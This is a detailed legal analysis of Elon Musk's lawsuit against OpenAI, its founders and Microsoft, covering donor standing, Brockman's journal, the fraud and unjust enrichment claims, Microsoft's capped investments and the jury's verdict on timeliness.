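Much of the scholarship that the courts and lawyers drew on predates this case. The legal scholar Kenneth Karst, whom Traynor quoted at length, supported letting private parties help enforce charities' duties because the state's supervision was inadequate. But he was writing about a charity's own trustees, who know what is happening inside it. A donor may know much less, though Musk, as a founder and former co-chair, had known more than most.

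OpenAI cited two scholars of donor standing. Iris Goodwin found in 2005 that nearly all modern American authorities denied donors standing to enforce a restricted gift to a public charity unless they had expressly kept a right to get the gift back. This supports OpenAI's account of the traditional rule, but she wrote seven years before the *Restatement (Third)* changed its position. Evelyn Brody, writing in 2007, read the commentary to the new *Restatement* as covering restricted gifts to charitable corporations but not gifts for their general purposes. On her reading, Musk could sue only if he had restricted his gifts, which was also the disputed question in his claim itself.

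California judges have also expressed doubts about donor suits. In a case involving school booster clubs, the California Courts of Appeal (2014) accepted that trustees and identifiable beneficiaries may sometimes enforce a trust, but contrasted this with letting "any disgruntled donor" sue personally for damages. That concern applies most strongly to donors who want money for themselves, and less to a donor who asks a court to hold a charity to its purpose.

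Because Gonzalez Rogers is a federal trial judge, her ruling on state law does not bind California's courts, or even other judges in her district. Other donors can cite her reasoning, especially on donor-advised funds, where there was little earlier authority, but the next judge may follow *Horiike* instead. The verdict on the deadline left her ruling untested, and an appeals court would decide the question without deferring to her.

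An appeal by Musk could therefore put his standing at risk. The Ninth Circuit must decide whether a claimant has Article III standing before it considers anything else, as Smith and Bress did in *Pinkert*. If it found that Musk had given up his interest in the money when he paid it to Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, the charitable trust claim would fail in federal court before the judges considered whether he had sued in time.

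## The evidence that OpenAI broke its promises, and the defence

Even if Musk's gifts created a charitable trust that he had the right to enforce, he still had to show that OpenAI had breached it by using the gifts for something other than the trust's purpose. Musk said OpenAI took gifts meant for a nonprofit, open-source project and used them to build a closed, profit-making company. The jurors heard a lot of evidence about this but never had to rule on it.

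Musk's lawyers sometimes described the breach more loosely. When Brockman testified that he had "never been certain" what Musk was suing him for, Molo told him it was for breaching OpenAI's mission to develop safe AI for the benefit of humanity, KTVU reported. Almost any corporate structure could serve that mission, so a breach would be hard to prove. Jurors could more easily check the two terms Musk claimed to have set, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would share its technology.

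### The assurances of 2017

In August and September 2017 the four founders argued for about six weeks over how to pay for computing power. Piedmont Exedra reported that they considered a for-profit subsidiary, a combination with Tesla and a new cryptocurrency. The talks broke down over control, and on 20 September Musk sent an ultimatum telling the others to leave or, if they wanted more of his money, commit to the nonprofit. He wrote that he had "had enough" and that without that commitment he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup.

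Altman answered the next day that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Other reassurances went through Zilis. Brockman told her he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", and Altman told her he was happy to keep it and continue supporting it. In November Brockman and Sutskever brought Musk ideas for raising more donations. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would try to remain a nonprofit because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". Gonzalez Rogers set out these messages in her January 2026 order, available on FindLaw.

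Altman and Brockman described what they wanted or would try to do, and neither wrote that OpenAI would never create a for-profit arm. Brockman testified that he had made no such promise. Zilis conceded under cross-examination that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to avoid a for-profit subsidiary, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. Her concession hurt Musk because she was close to him and had received some of the reassurances herself. Savitt later told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that only Musk had testified to false promises in 2017 and 2018.

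Still, Musk had asked for a commitment and received friendly answers, and he could reasonably have felt reassured. But Brockman's testimony about what happened next weakens Musk's account. He said Musk would not resume his quarterly gifts unless the other three agreed to stay for two years, not to recruit OpenAI's employees after leaving, and to let him fill two more seats on the board. They did not agree, and the gifts did not resume. If this is right, Musk knew he had not obtained the firm commitment he wanted.

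Zilis called the outcome a "weird halfway breakup". She said the other founders accepted the nonprofit structure but remained interested in a company that could attract investors. That is probably the fairest short description of their position, which was somewhere between a promise to keep the nonprofit structure and a refusal to do so. It leaves open whether Altman and Brockman were honest with Musk about how interested they still were.

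### Brockman's private notes

Musk's best evidence on that question came from Brockman's personal journal, which OpenAI had to hand over before trial. About a hundred typed pages of it covered the six weeks of negotiations alone.

In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". KTVU's log of the trial reports the $1 billion question as a statement that the plan would make him that much. The judge quotes it as a question, which is less damning but still shows that Brockman was thinking about his own fortune.

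The entries from November were worse for OpenAI. After Brockman and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman recorded that he and Sutskever had concluded "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a "very nasty fight" if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, and thought Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, which would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that it would be nice to be "making the billions".

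Musk's lawyers treated Brockman's entry about a lie as a confession. But Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed, so he may have decided not to make a promise he might break. OpenAI did not create a for-profit within three months. It took 16 months to announce OpenAI LP and almost eight years to form a public benefit corporation. However, the innocent reading does not fit well with Brockman's renewed assurance to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI would try to stay a nonprofit. If he thought in November that he could not honestly say this, he should have told Musk what had changed.

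Brockman testified that the journal was a "stream of thought" in which he tried to work things out, and that it contained contradictory statements. The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk* reported that he said there was "nothing in there I'm ashamed of". According to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*, he said the entry about stealing the nonprofit referred to voting Musk off the board. He said that removing Musk would have served the mission, but that "it would be hard to look at yourself in the mirror".

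The explanation is plausible. *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, another report on Brockman's testimony, confirms that the founders considered removing Musk. They never held the vote, and Musk resigned. However, in the entry Brockman called it wrong to convert the nonprofit "without him", and removing Musk would only have been a way to do that. The founders later created a for-profit without him, though it began as a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control, a milder change than the conversion Brockman had in mind.

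Molo also used the journal to argue that Brockman had acted for money. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth almost $30 billion, and Molo asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reported that Brockman denied that his conduct made him "morally bankrupt". He also acknowledged that his early pay included a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, which Musk learned about only by asking in 2017. Birchall had warned Musk that this arrangement would make Brockman more loyal to Altman.

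Brockman's wealth gave him a motive, but it was not itself a breach. Molo told the jury in his closing argument that there was "nothing wrong with people making money at a non-profit". He contrasted OpenAI with a university endowment, whose managers could earn more at a hedge fund but stay partly to serve the university, and said that relationship had been "completely flipped on its head" at OpenAI.

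### The two fraud claims

In his charitable trust claim, Musk cited the founders' assurances as evidence of the terms on which OpenAI held his money. He also alleged that the assurances were themselves fraudulent, because Altman and Brockman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit while secretly planning the opposite.

To prove fraud in California, a claimant must show that the defendant knowingly made a false representation and intended the claimant to rely on it. The claimant must also have reasonably relied on it and suffered harm. A promise counts as a false representation if the person making it does not intend to keep it. Changing one's mind later is not fraud, so Musk needed evidence of what the founders were thinking when they reassured him. The journal contained some evidence of Brockman's thinking, but much less of Altman's.

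OpenAI argued in its motion for summary judgment that the statements were not factual claims and that Musk had already given most of his money by the time he heard them. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because she thought that jurors could read Brockman's notes as showing an intention to deceive and that the timing affected only the amount of damages or the deadline for suing. But the timing made Musk's claim for compensation small, because nearly everything he gave after September 2017 was rent.

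It was harder for Musk to show that he had believed the assurances. He said in his deposition that in 2017 he had "started to suspect that he was being swindled". The judge did not think this settled the matter, because Altman and Brockman had reassured him after he voiced doubts, and he had then kept paying the rent. She also found a real dispute about when he discovered the alleged fraud, so the claim survived.

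Musk based his constructive fraud claim on a duty he said OpenAI owed him under the charitable trust. OpenAI's only argument against the claim was that he had no standing to enforce the trust, so when the judge rejected that argument, this claim survived too.

Musk agreed to drop both fraud claims in filings that MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reported on 21 April 2026, and the judge approved this on 24 April. He said he wanted to focus on the claims most closely related to making OpenAI keep to its charitable mission. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) gives a more practical explanation. The fraud claims were worth much less to Musk because he had stopped seeking compensation for his own losses, and the judge had ruled that without it he could not get punitive damages, which are meant to punish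 a wrongdoer.

After Musk dropped his ordinary fraud claim, he depended more heavily on the judge's disputed ruling that a donor could enforce a charitable trust. Brunson told Fortune (2026) that fraud offers a way around the rule against donor lawsuits, because a donor can sue over a lie told to get his money. But Brunson doubted that the fraud claim would have succeeded unless the founders had explicitly promised never to create a for-profit subsidiary.

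### OpenAI LP and Microsoft's money

The assurances mattered less to the charitable trust claim than what OpenAI did after Musk left. When it created OpenAI LP in March 2019, it moved all its employees to the new company. An OpenAI representative testified before trial that it also moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. This transfer was probably Musk's strongest evidence of a breach, because it put research that his gifts had helped pay for into a business with private investors.

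OpenAI answered that the nonprofit controlled the business and that investors' profits were capped. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the cap was "north of $250 billion" and that investors had to reach it before the nonprofit shared in what was left. Musk called the cap "illusory". The order shows that each of Microsoft's investments had its own cap.

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Other terms |
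|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Microsoft became the exclusive cloud supplier and got a one-year exclusive licence to sell one model |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | More supercomputers and wider commercial rights |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from January 2025 | More supercomputers and wider rights to OpenAI's technology |

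Together these limits come to $92 billion, the return that Microsoft's president projected in a January 2023 memo to its board. Nadella confirmed the figure at trial but said the return could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reported. Investors need the chance of a large profit to accept that kind of risk, but this does not make a large profit compatible with a promise to stay a nonprofit.

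Musk testified that the 2019 and 2021 investments did not break the trust because their returns were capped. He added that a cap would not help if it was high enough to make profits effectively unlimited, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He dated the breach to 2023 and told the jury that OpenAI had no right to shift most of the nonprofit's value into a business, KTVU reported.

The figures only partly support this distinction. The 2019 deal, which Musk accepted, let Microsoft earn 20 times its money, while the 2023 deal initially allowed six times. But the 2023 deal was much bigger, and its cap kept rising. If the increases compound, the cap grows from $60 billion to about $124 billion after four of them, and at that rate it may never limit what an investor earns. OpenAI had also moved its staff and research out of the nonprofit four years before the date Musk chose for the breach.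 He could have proved an earlier breach more easily, but would have had more difficulty meeting the filing deadline.

The 2019 agreement gave Musk more direct evidence on open source. While Microsoft had its exclusive licence to the model, OpenAI could not release it as open source. If Musk gave money on the condition that OpenAI would share everything it safely could, a contract to keep a model closed for commercial reasons looks like a breach. The weaker wording in OpenAI's certificate was more compatible with such a deal.

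The two sides also disagreed about how open OpenAI had been before. KTVU reported that Brockman answered no when asked whether OpenAI had open sourced any technology while Musk was there. That seems at odds with an email shown to a Microsoft witness, in which the company's chief scientist wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly". Perhaps Brockman was distinguishing published research from released technology. In her closing argument, Eddy said that OpenAI had moved away from open source to avoid speeding up its competitors, which could be a safety or a commercial reason.

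### The defence of the for-profit arm

OpenAI argued that it could not have pursued its mission on donations. Brockman testified that the company spent $30 million on computing power in 2017 and now spends $50 billion a year. Altman said that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

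Molo pointed out that Stanford had raised over $3 billion in a single year. That would cover only about 6 per cent of OpenAI's present computing costs, but it might have been enough for a time in 2019, when Microsoft made its first investment of $1 billion. However, OpenAI had raised only about $133 million in five years, so it is hard to imagine it raising that much from donors. The need for money is a persuasive explanation of why OpenAI changed, but it is less useful as a legal defence, because a trustee who runs short of money does not gain the right to ignore the terms of a gift.

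OpenAI also argued that nobody had stolen anything, because the nonprofit still existed and had become extremely rich. Altman testified that he found the accusation "difficult to even wrap my head around", since OpenAI had created one of the largest charities in the world. Eddy put its assets at roughly $200 billion, which fits its 26 per cent share of a company valued at $852 billion. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, said the nonprofit had turned $60 million into that sum. Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, testified that for-profit affiliates are "pretty much the norm" for large nonprofits, citing Mozilla and the pasta-sauce maker Newman's Own.

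Hemel's evidence answers the broadest version of Musk's complaint, that a charity cannot own a business. Musk himself did not hold that view. His narrower complaint was that the business had taken over, and a charity can own shares worth $200 billion and still do very little charitable work. Nadella's testimony gave this complaint some support. Under cross-examination, he said he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. He did not run the nonprofit and may have missed something, but he led its most important partner.

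Whether the nonprofit gained from the 2025 restructuring depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Under the old structure, it would receive what was left after investors reached the limits on their returns. Under the new one, it owns a fixed share and investors have no limit. If the old limits totalled $250 billion and the nonprofit got nothing until investors reached them, a $200 billion payout of profits would give the nonprofit nothing under the old structure and $52 billion under the new one. A $1 trillion payout would give it $750 billion under the old structure and $260 billion under the new one. The real limits were more complicated, but Molo had a point when he told the jury that OpenAI gave up something important by removing the cap. OpenAI would reply that a stake with a market value today is better than a claim on profits that may never come.

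The defence also relied on the nonprofit's control over the company, but Musk's lawyers had evidence that this control was weak in practice. Helen Toner, who was on the nonprofit's board when it fired Altman in 2023, testified by video that he had not given the board "candid and complete information" about safety risks and that she had become used to "the board not being informed about things". Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, acknowledged that his company had at one time supplied 98 per cent of the for-profit's capital and effectively had to approve major transactions, according to GeekWire. He added that Microsoft had never refused approval. OpenAI called board member Jeremy Kolter, who said that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety, but he joined the board in August 2024, after the events Toner described.

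Molo used evidence from Toner and other former colleagues to attack Altman's honesty. Altman agreed that there had been a "breakdown of trust" with the board but denied trying to deceive it. The 2023 dispute shows little about what he intended in 2017, but it may have affected whether jurors believed his account of the 2017 conversations.

OpenAI's other main argument was that Musk had wanted a for-profit himself. Altman testified that Musk first suggested taking 90 per cent of the shares and later asked for less, though always a majority. Altman said that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Brockman testified that Musk wanted a larger stake partly to pay for a colony on Mars. He also described a meeting in August 2017 at which Musk became very angry about not getting his terms. "I actually thought he was going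 to hit me," Brockman said.

In February 2018 Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Brockman objected that the research would be secret and that Tesla, an ordinary for-profit company, had a different mission. Musk had also considered offering Altman a seat on Tesla's board, which Zilis said was "on the table" in late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). By Brockman's account, Musk told OpenAI's staff when he left that he would develop advanced AI at Tesla and that catching up mattered more than safety.

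This was the most effective part of the defence as a story, because it made Musk look like a rival who had lost a fight for control, but its legal value was more limited. If Musk was willing to merge OpenAI into Tesla, he probably did not think his gifts required it to remain an independent nonprofit forever, which weakens his claim to have set that term. But if he did set it, his later willingness to break it would not excuse OpenAI, because a charitable trust exists for the public and not for the donor. Gonzalez Rogers also noted that Musk had insisted during the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". Several witnesses to his behaviour also had a lot of money at stake, including Brockman, with $30 billion, and Josh Achiam, an employee with a stake worth more than $50 million, who testified that Musk called him a "jackass" for raising safety concerns.

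### The claim against Microsoft

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He had to prove that Microsoft knew OpenAI's leaders were breaching a duty and that it gave them substantial help. Vague suspicion was not enough, but he could prove knowledge indirectly, with evidence that Microsoft must have known. The claim depended on the one against OpenAI, and the judge told the jurors that if they cleared OpenAI, they would clear Microsoft too.

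Microsoft had plainly helped OpenAI grow, so in its motion for summary judgment it disputed only how much it had known. Musk's best-known evidence was an email of 7 March 2018 from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Altman had just told Microsoft about a plan for a commercial venture selling AI hardware and related services, and Scott wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He said he could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

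Scott testified that he was asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue the plan, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, not Musk. Later that year he learned over dinner with Altman that Hoffman was investing in the for-profit and joining the nonprofit's board, which answered his question. His account is believable, but he had written about "donors" in the plural, and one donor's approval does not show that the others agreed. Under cross-examination he said he did not know whether Microsoft had checked that the deal complied with nonprofit law, because others handled the legal work.

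The email shows that a senior executive saw why donors might object, but not that Microsoft knew of a breach, because Scott wrote it a year before OpenAI LP existed and about a different commercial plan. Musk therefore needed later evidence. In notes from October 2020, Microsoft executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" what was presumably OpenAI. In the same notes, Nadella said they needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". In 2022 Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that would remove the nonprofit from formal control. Gonzalez Rogers thought all this evidence was enough for a jury to consider, even though no witness had said that anyone told Microsoft about a duty to Musk.

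Nadella testified that Musk never contacted him to object when Microsoft first invested in 2019, licensed GPT-3 in 2020 or invested $10 billion in 2023, though the two men had each other's phone numbers. He also said that Microsoft's support had been commercial from the beginning, when it gave OpenAI cheap computing power and expected publicity in return, Quartz (2026) reported. Wetter testified that Microsoft's checks had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk". This was a good defence because the claim required actual knowledge. If Musk's terms were never written down and his own staff did not know about them, it is hard to see how Microsoft could have known that OpenAI was breaking them.

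### Evidence about the dangers of AI

Musk said he had helped found OpenAI because he feared what would happen if one company controlled advanced AI. His lawyers called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, to tell the jury how serious the danger was. In pre-trial testimony in December 2025, Russell had discussed the risk of human extinction, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

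OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell's evidence as unreliable. She mostly refused, but barred his opinion on how likely a catastrophe was. On 30 April, before the jury came in, Molo argued that her ruling covered only numerical estimates and that Russell could still mention the risk. She told him that Russell could not discuss a catastrophe or human extinction at all. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she said. When Molo insisted that the risk was real, she called it ironic that his client was "developing the same technology".

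Musk still got some of the message across. When asked on the stand about the worst case, he answered "that AI kills everyone", and the judge warned him not to make such statements again. Russell testified on 4 May about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*. He also said that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence would have a very big advantage, and that the race to develop it was itself a threat to humanity.

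The restriction made Musk's case less emotionally forceful, but probably did little to weaken it legally. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* noted that Russell's testimony did not by itself show a breach of any specific founding commitment. Evidence about extinction would not have done so either. OpenAI's founders had all agreed in 2015 that AI could be dangerous. The judge did let jurors hear evidence about OpenAI's own safety practices, including evidence from Toner and Kolter, which was more relevant to whether the nonprofit was really in control.

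## Unjust enrichment as a substitute for the contract claim

Musk took two claims against the OpenAI defendants to trial, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He had chosen unjust enrichment over his contract claim in October 2025. He could win on it even if the jurors found neither a contract nor a trust, and it covered one more defendant. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that the verdict form named Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation under both claims, but OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, only under unjust enrichment.

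### What the claim requires

In her January 2026 order, available on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers took the test for unjust enrichment from a 2014 California case, *Prakashpalan v. Engstrom*. A claimant must show that the defendant received a benefit at the claimant's expense and that keeping it would be unjust.

In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) objected that California law does not recognise unjust enrichment as a separate claim. Federal courts treat such a claim as one in quasi-contract, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Astiana v. Hain Celestial* (2015). The court then imposes a duty to repay, even if the parties never agreed on anything, when the defendant received the benefit through "mistake, fraud, coercion, or request".

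Suppose a woman mistypes an account number and sends $5,000 to a stranger. They have no contract, and the stranger has done nothing wrong, but he has money she never meant him to have. A court will normally make him pay it back.

Now suppose she deliberately sends $5,000 to a food bank, and a year later it changes in a way she dislikes. The food bank has also received a benefit at her expense, but she meant it to keep the money, and her disappointment does not make keeping it unjust. She was wrong about what the food bank would do later, not about whom she was paying. To recover the money, she would need something more, such as a lie that persuaded her to give or a shared understanding about what the food bank would do in return.

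Musk was in the second position, because he had meant OpenAI to have his money. In passages of his complaint that OpenAI quoted, he accused the defendants of soliciting the money under a "false pretense". He also alleged that both sides understood he was giving it on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and share its technology. At the January hearing his lawyers conceded that the claim was proceeding on a quasi-contract theory, so the judge applied a two-year deadline instead of the three years allowed for fraud.

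### Suing in tort and for restitution

OpenAI objected that Musk could not sue in tort and also seek restitution for the same conduct. A tort is a civil wrong, such as fraud, for which the victim can claim damages. Restitution means giving back what one has gained. OpenAI relied on *McBride v. Boughton*, a 2004 California decision under which a claimant may choose to seek restitution instead of suing in tort. Federal trial judges had dismissed unjust enrichment claims on this ground, including in *Zeichner v. Nord Security* (2024), where the plaintiffs were also bringing tort claims over "the same alleged conduct". OpenAI said Musk was doing the same by also suing for fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust.

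Musk cited another 2024 decision, *SVF II Aggregator v. Shafi*, which allowed a claimant to plead fraud and unjust enrichment as alternatives. OpenAI answered that the decision concerned only federal procedure. A federal court hearing a claim under state law follows its own procedure but must apply the state's substantive law, and OpenAI argued that the duty to choose was substantive.

Gonzalez Rogers found that the two theories relied on different facts, so she did not have to decide who was right. The unjust enrichment claim concerned an implied agreement that OpenAI had allegedly failed to keep, while the fraud claim concerned what the defendants had told Musk before and after he gave his money.

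This distinction makes sense in principle. Jurors could have believed that Altman was sincere in 2017 and still thought it unfair for OpenAI to keep Musk's money after changing course. But the distinction is hard to reconcile with the judge's own order of May 2025, in which Gonzalez Rogers let the unjust enrichment claim proceed because of the conduct Musk had alleged in his claims for breach of an implied contract, constructive fraud and fraud. By January, Musk had narrowed his theory, although the facts had not changed.

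The judge also compared unjust enrichment only with fraud, although OpenAI had listed the charitable trust claim as a tort too. Unjust enrichment overlapped more with the charitable trust claim, because Musk relied in both on the alleged conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology. Courts have traditionally treated breach of trust as separate from tort, which is a good answer to OpenAI, but the judge did not give it.

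When Musk dropped his fraud claims in April 2026, he removed most of this objection. By then he had abandoned all three claims that the judge had used to support unjust enrichment in May 2025. She had also written in that order that an unjust enrichment claim must fail if it depends on the same allegations as dismissed claims. This rule did not clearly apply, because Musk had given up the three claims rather than lost them on the merits. But the unjust enrichment claim now had little support apart from the alleged understanding about his gifts, which was also the basis of the trust claim.

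### A donor who expected no payment

OpenAI also argued that Musk had never expected anyone to pay him. If a homeowner asks a roofer to fix a leak and they never discuss the price, the roofer can recover the reasonable value of his work, because both expected him to be paid. Lawyers call this claim quantum meruit. A neighbour who fixes the leak as a favour cannot later demand payment. OpenAI cited *Taylor v. Google*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, for the rule that both sides must have expected payment.

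On this view, Musk was like the neighbour. OpenAI added that, under tax law, a payment is generally not a charitable contribution if the giver expects a substantial benefit in return. Musk could hardly claim both that he had made charitable gifts and that he had expected OpenAI to pay for them.

The judge answered that quantum meruit is for services, but Musk's theory was not about his services. She compared two of California's model jury instructions to show the difference. She also noted that OpenAI seemed to have abandoned the argument in its reply brief before raising it again at the hearing.

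Her answer is right on this point. The woman who mistyped the account number did not expect the stranger to pay her, yet she can still recover her money, so expecting payment cannot be a requirement for every quasi-contract claim. But the ruling also limited what Musk could claim. If his theory was not about services, it is hard to see how the recruiting, advice and introductions he stressed at trial could count as benefits OpenAI had to pay for.

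The judge did not explain which kind of quasi-contract claim Musk had. She rejected as a "false dichotomy" OpenAI's assumption that it had to be either quantum meruit or fraud, but she did not name an alternative. Musk had not paid by mistake or under coercion, and his lawyers had told her that the claim was not proceeding as fraud, which leaves payment at OpenAI's request. The best description is probably that OpenAI asked for money and accepted it on an understanding that it later ignored.

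OpenAI's lawyers disputed that version too, writing, "An expectation of adherence to conditions is not an expectation of compensation." They cited *Coleman v. Frontier Mission Fellowship* (2023), in which a man said he had donated his services on the condition that a university would keep a campus permanently. The California Court of Appeal rejected his quasi-contract claim as an attempt to enforce a conditional donation. It found no authority for using such a claim to recover the value of a conditional donation from a nonprofit.

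Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss *Coleman*, which was probably OpenAI's best authority on this claim. *Coleman* is unpublished and so not binding, and it can be distinguished because it concerned services. But its reasoning about conditional donations would apply equally to cash, and an appeals court might give it more weight.

Finally, OpenAI argued that a donor who has no right to enforce a charitable trust cannot enforce it through an unjust enrichment claim instead. In *Siebach v. Brigham Young University*, a Utah appeals court ruled in 2015 that donors could not use unjust enrichment, among other claims, to enforce their wishes for money they had given. The judge in Musk's case rejected OpenAI's argument because she had already found that he had standing to enforce the trust. If a higher court disagreed with that finding, his unjust enrichment claim would also be at risk.

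### An agreement Musk no longer alleged

Musk had given up his contract claim, yet his unjust enrichment claim still relied on an implied agreement. The judge could accept this because quasi-contract does not require an enforceable agreement. Even if the understanding between Musk and OpenAI was too vague to be a contract, it could help explain why it was unfair for OpenAI to keep his money. Similarly, if a buyer pays a $5,000 deposit on a house and the deal turns out to be too vague to enforce, courts normally make the seller return the deposit, because both of them knew what the money was for.

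A critic could reply that if Musk and OpenAI had a real agreement, contract law should decide what its terms were and whether OpenAI broke them. If they had none, it is difficult to say which terms OpenAI failed to follow. Under the judge's approach, Musk could rely on the parts of the alleged deal that helped him without proving that the deal was definite enough to enforce. OpenAI would then lose a protection of contract law, which requires definite terms partly so that people are not bound by obligations they never clearly accepted.

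The critic is right that a vague understanding should not become binding just because the claim has a new name. But restitution, in its simplest form, only takes back a benefit, whereas a successful contract claim would have held OpenAI to its promise or made it pay for the breach. It may therefore be reasonable to require less certainty about the terms for restitution. This argument is much weaker if the claimant wants far more than he gave, as Musk did.

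The house deposit is also an imperfect comparison, because the buyer got nothing for his money. OpenAI operated as a nonprofit for more than three years before it announced its for-profit arm, and it spent Musk's money on the research and offices he meant to support. He could answer that he was paying for a lasting institution, and that the for-profit arm later took over the staff and technology his gifts had helped fund.

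Restitution normally goes to the person at whose expense the defendant gained, so Musk's claim fit unjust enrichment even less well after he changed his mind about who should receive the money. OpenAI (2026) pointed out in an April 2026 filing that he had originally proposed, in January, that the nonprofit pay him. In April he told the court that he "will not seek an award for himself", MLex reported. He now wanted the money to go to the nonprofit, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

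The change made it harder to accuse Musk of suing for personal profit. But the nonprofit was a defendant to this claim, so he was accusing it of unjustly keeping a benefit while asking the court to give it more. The new request made sense only against Altman, Brockman and the for-profit company, and it made unjust enrichment look like a second version of the trust claim.

### The claim against Microsoft

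Musk also sued Microsoft for unjust enrichment. In May 2025 the judge let that claim proceed because it relied on the same conduct as two surviving claims, which alleged that Microsoft had interfered with his contract and aided and abetted a breach of duty. In January 2026 she granted Microsoft summary judgment on the unjust enrichment claim.

Journalists and lawyers emphasised different reasons the judge gave for her ruling. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that Musk lacked a "quasi-contractual relationship" with Microsoft. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* stressed that he could still seek unjust enrichment as a remedy for aiding and abetting.

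On the first, she relied on *Roadrunner v. T.G.S. Transportation*, a 2021 ruling by another federal trial court in California, which requires the defendant to have received a benefit from the claimant. Musk gave money to OpenAI, and Microsoft later paid billions of dollars for rights to OpenAI's technology and profits under its own contracts. Even if Musk's gifts helped produce that technology, Microsoft received nothing directly from him.

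The other reason was that the claim duplicated the one for aiding and abetting. Musk's lawyers conceded at the hearing that both claims used the same evidence and asked for the same relief. California law allows a court to take the gains of someone who aids and abets a breach of fiduciary duty, as a state appeals court held in *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), so Musk could still ask for Microsoft's profits if he won the aiding and abetting claim.

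The ruling may still have hurt his case against Microsoft. To prove aiding and abetting, he had to show that Microsoft actually knew of a breach. He had argued that unjust enrichment required only that Microsoft should have known, which would have been much easier to prove. The judge did not decide whether he was right.

The judge's insistence on a direct benefit also raises a question about the other defendants. Musk's money went to the nonprofit through YC.org and the donor-advised funds. Altman and Brockman did not receive it personally, and OpenAI Group PBC did not exist until five years after his last payment. The judge contrasted Microsoft with the OpenAI defendants as a group and did not apply the *Roadrunner* test to each of them, which OpenAI's motion had not asked her to do. Musk could argue that these defendants were much closer to the nonprofit than Microsoft was, since Altman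 and Brockman ran it and OpenAI Group PBC took over the business that had grown out of it.

### The jury instructions and closing arguments

Gonzalez Rogers gave the jurors 17 pages of instructions on 14 May 2026. Local News Matters described the instructions but mentioned unjust enrichment only in connection with the two-year deadline. The jurors probably heard a version of the *Prakashpalan* test, because the parties had set it out for the judge in a joint statement of what each claim required.

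The verdict form called the claim "Restitution based on Unjust Enrichment", which matches her reading of it as quasi-contract. The form had a separate question about lateness for each of the two claims against the OpenAI defendants, so the jurors could have found only one of them late. They found both late and answered only two of the form's eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026).

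One question the jury skipped concerned unclean hands, the defence that a claimant's own serious misconduct in the same matter should prevent him from winning. The defence suits a claim about fairness. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers told the jury in closing that Musk had wanted to control the technology himself. That may have made him look hypocritical, but wanting control in 2017 is not obviously serious misconduct.

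The closing arguments were mostly about the trust claim, but some points applied equally to unjust enrichment. Molo told the jurors that Brockman had promised to donate $100,000 to the nonprofit and never paid it. Brockman had also put no money into the for-profit company, in which his stake was now worth $30 billion. Molo presented this as the result of a breach of trust, but it was also his most vivid evidence that someone had gained unfairly.

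It did not show that Brockman had gained at Musk's expense. Brockman's shares came from the company, so Musk would have had to trace their value back to his own gifts.

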